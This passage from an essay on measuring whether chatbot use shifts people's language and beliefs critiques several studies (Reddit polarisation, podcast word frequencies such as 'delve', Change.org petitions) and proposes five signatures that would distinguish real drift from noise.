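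Their evidence about who used ChatGPT is also doubtful. Three of the four periods they compared came before its release, yet their detection software gave the average comment only a 29 per cent chance of being written by a human. The fall in hostility is more credible, because it happened after November 2022 and not after November 2021. But people may have calmed down because the midterm campaign of autumn 2022 had ended.

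Wang and colleagues caution that their results are limited because comments show what people express and who is posting, neither of which is the same as what people believe. A forum can become more polarised without anyone changing their opinion, if committed partisans post more or a chatbot sharpens their replies.

### Signatures of real drift

Any one of these tests can mislead, but real drift should leave several marks that noise would rarely produce together:

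- The change goes in a direction that researchers predicted beforehand by auditing the model. If nothing had happened, five unrelated outcomes would all move in the predicted directions only about once in 32 attempts.
- It is larger where people use the model more. Comparing places is safer than comparing individuals, because users influence the non-users around them.
- It slows, stops or reverses when the model's bias does.
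- Outcomes that the model has no reason to affect stay the same, and false dates produce no effect.
- It lasts from one measurement to the next, for at least as long as the model keeps the bias.

Yakura and colleagues come closest to showing all five. They enlarged their podcast study to 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted speech and ranked words by how strongly ChatGPT favours them. Of the 36 words in the top 1 per cent, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the average increase was smaller further down the ranking. When the researchers tested 28 earlier months as false release dates for ChatGPT, they found almost no change. The rise of "delve" again varied between fields, plausibly in line with how much each used ChatGPT, although the study did not measure use.

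The evidence has gaps. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, although a simple prediction from the ranking was that they would. The later fall of "delve" in both speech and print could have happened because a newer model uses the word less or because people began to avoid it. Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking words that a new model uses less and that nobody has publicly linked to AI.

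Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports a direct influence on speech. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern. The effect outlasted the conversation, but the researchers measured it only minutes later.

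The table compares this work with the petition and Reddit studies.

| Signature | Words in podcasts | Petitions on Change.org | Political slant on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted from an audit | Yes for favoured words, no for avoided ones | No | No, predicted from theory |
| Larger where use is heavier | Probably | Yes, judged by access to the tool | Unclear |
| Follows changes in the model | Unclear | Partly, as style varied while the company tested instructions | Not tested |
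| No effect on false dates or unrelated outcomes | Yes for false dates | Largely, as countries moved in parallel before the launch | No |
| Persistence | Yes for some words, no for "delve" | Eleven weeks | Three months at most |

All three studies measured words that people wrote or spoke. No chatbot research described so far has shown most of these signatures for a belief, a level of confidence or a habit such as apologising. The research on Fox News showed most of them for votes, so the standard is not impossibly high.

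A study that finds no change is evidence against drift only if it could have detected a change of the size people fear, so it should report the largest effect its data can't rule out. Suppose audits found that the leading chatbots overstated their certainty about some claim for several years, and surveys could detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations. If belief in the claim changed equally in places with heavy and light chatbot use, and didn't shift when the companies corrected their models, that would be strong evidence against drift on that claim.

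*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how a clear prediction can fail. If people were taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of Reddit, requests for information on Reddit should have fallen. The estimated change at ChatGPT's launch was slightly upward, and within the range of the estimates for 66 other dates. Requests also did not fall in the 60 per cent of communities that the researchers had kept out of their exploratory work so they could test the result on data they had not already explored.
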